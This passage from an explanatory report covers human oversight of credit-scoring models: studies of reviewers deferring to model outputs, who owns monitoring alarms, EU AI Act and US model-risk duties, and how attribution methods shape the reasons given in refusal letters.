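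Reviewers of single decisions face a different problem, which is deference to the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases to diagnose. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without help, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. Adding the images made no statistically significant difference, even though some of them highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

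*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested numerical features, which is closer to a lender's situation. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, and only some could see how much weight it gave each feature. Seeing the weights of a simple model helped people predict what the model would do, but they corrected its large mistakes on unusual apartments less well than people who could not see the weights. The researchers suspected information overload.

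But reviewers do not always defer to the model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had miscalculated some of the risk model's inputs in live use, so staff saw wrong scores. Staff, who also had the caller's account and other records, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault resembles those an importance monitor is meant to find, and the result suggests that a reviewer needs independent information more than a chart of attributions.

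A lender could act on this by having the underwriter read the application and record a decision before seeing the score. If the decision and the score disagree, the underwriter can then use the attributions to work out why. Attributions are useful to the second-tier analyst from the start, because that analyst is looking for a fault in the system, not judging an applicant. A lender can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting old cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

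### Who owns the alarm

Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and only 10 offered anything to address the problem. The reviewers list ownership of escalation as an open question. These are counts of sources, many of them vendors' websites, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that buying a monitoring tool won't solve it.

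The review recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alarms, who may change its settings and who may approve a response. When a fault involves more than one team, someone also has to coordinate the investigation. In the lender's scheme, the analyst does this until the alarm reaches the third tier, when the owner takes over.

The authority to suspend the model is the part of an escalation plan most easily left out. An analyst who can only send emails cannot stop a bad model. A model owner whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to wait for more data before acting. The lender can reduce that conflict of interest by letting the risk department suspend the model too, and by recording every decision not to act, with a reason and a date for the next check.

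### Duties under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that detects financial fraud is exempt from that category. Three articles bear on escalation:

- **Article 14** requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, override it, and stop the system.
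- **Article 26** covers the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, for instance to fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.
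- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

A bank that builds its own credit model is both its provider and its user. A financial institution meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on it. That exception doesn't cover the duty to appoint overseers with authority.

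Most of this does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for credit assessment and similar uses. The National Law Review reports that they now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Articles 14 and 26.

Article 72 is in a later chapter. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list it among the exceptions, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so Article 72 probably has little effect on credit models before December 2027.

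None of the three articles mentions feature importance or sets a numerical threshold. An attribution alarm by itself would rarely justify suspending a model under Article 26, but an analyst's finding that a fault is causing wrongful refusals, especially in one ethnic group, might well do so.

### Guidance for US banks

For 15 years the main US text was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter that articles on model monitoring still cite. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced it on April 17, 2026. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

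The new guidance is looser. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It describes good monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, with procedures for responding to problems. It also calls for clear accountability and for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. That description also fits the people who should be able to question an owner's decision to leave a model running.

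The guidance refers to the performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself and gives no alarm threshold of its own. It does not mention feature importance, though it does say that "interpretability measures" may be a practical way to assess the design of some models.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for AI (called "Super Intelligence" in the document), which Newsroom America reported on November 4, 2026. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, but it is meant more for generative models and AI agents. Its central principle is that the strictness of controls could depend on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology, which would also suit a tabular credit model. A lender following this principle would set a stricter trigger for a simple scorecard used to refuse mortgages than for an elaborate model used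 to sort marketing emails.

### Reasons owed to refused borrowers

The duty that depends most directly on attributions is the duty to explain credit refusals to applicants, which is separate from monitoring. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and "you did not reach the required score" is not specific enough.

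Regulation B doesn't mention SHAP or feature importance, but its official commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons, and both resemble attributions. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, this shortfall is exactly the SHAP value relative to the average applicant. The other compares them with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff. The choice can change the letter:

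| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 16 |

Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short by 10 points on income and 5 on credit history, so the main reason is income. Compared with applicants just above the cutoff, the shortfall is 2 points on income and 6 on credit history, so the main reason is credit history. Either letter would be acceptable, but a lender that switched methods would suddenly give different reasons even though the model hadn't changed.

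In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, whose national rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, adds a right to have a person review an automated assessment. Neither the ruling nor the directive requires a particular attribution method.

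These duties make a feature fault urgent even if it changes no decisions. Suppose the lender's pipeline records missing incomes as zero. Applicants with good salaries whom the model would have refused anyway because of their debts now get letters giving low income as the main reason. An accuracy check would never find this error, because the refusals themselves are correct, but a daily count of the reasons in refusal letters would show a jump in "income" at once. Such a jump is a good second signal for the third tier. In the US, the 30-day limit usually gives the owner time to hold the letters while the analyst checks the data.
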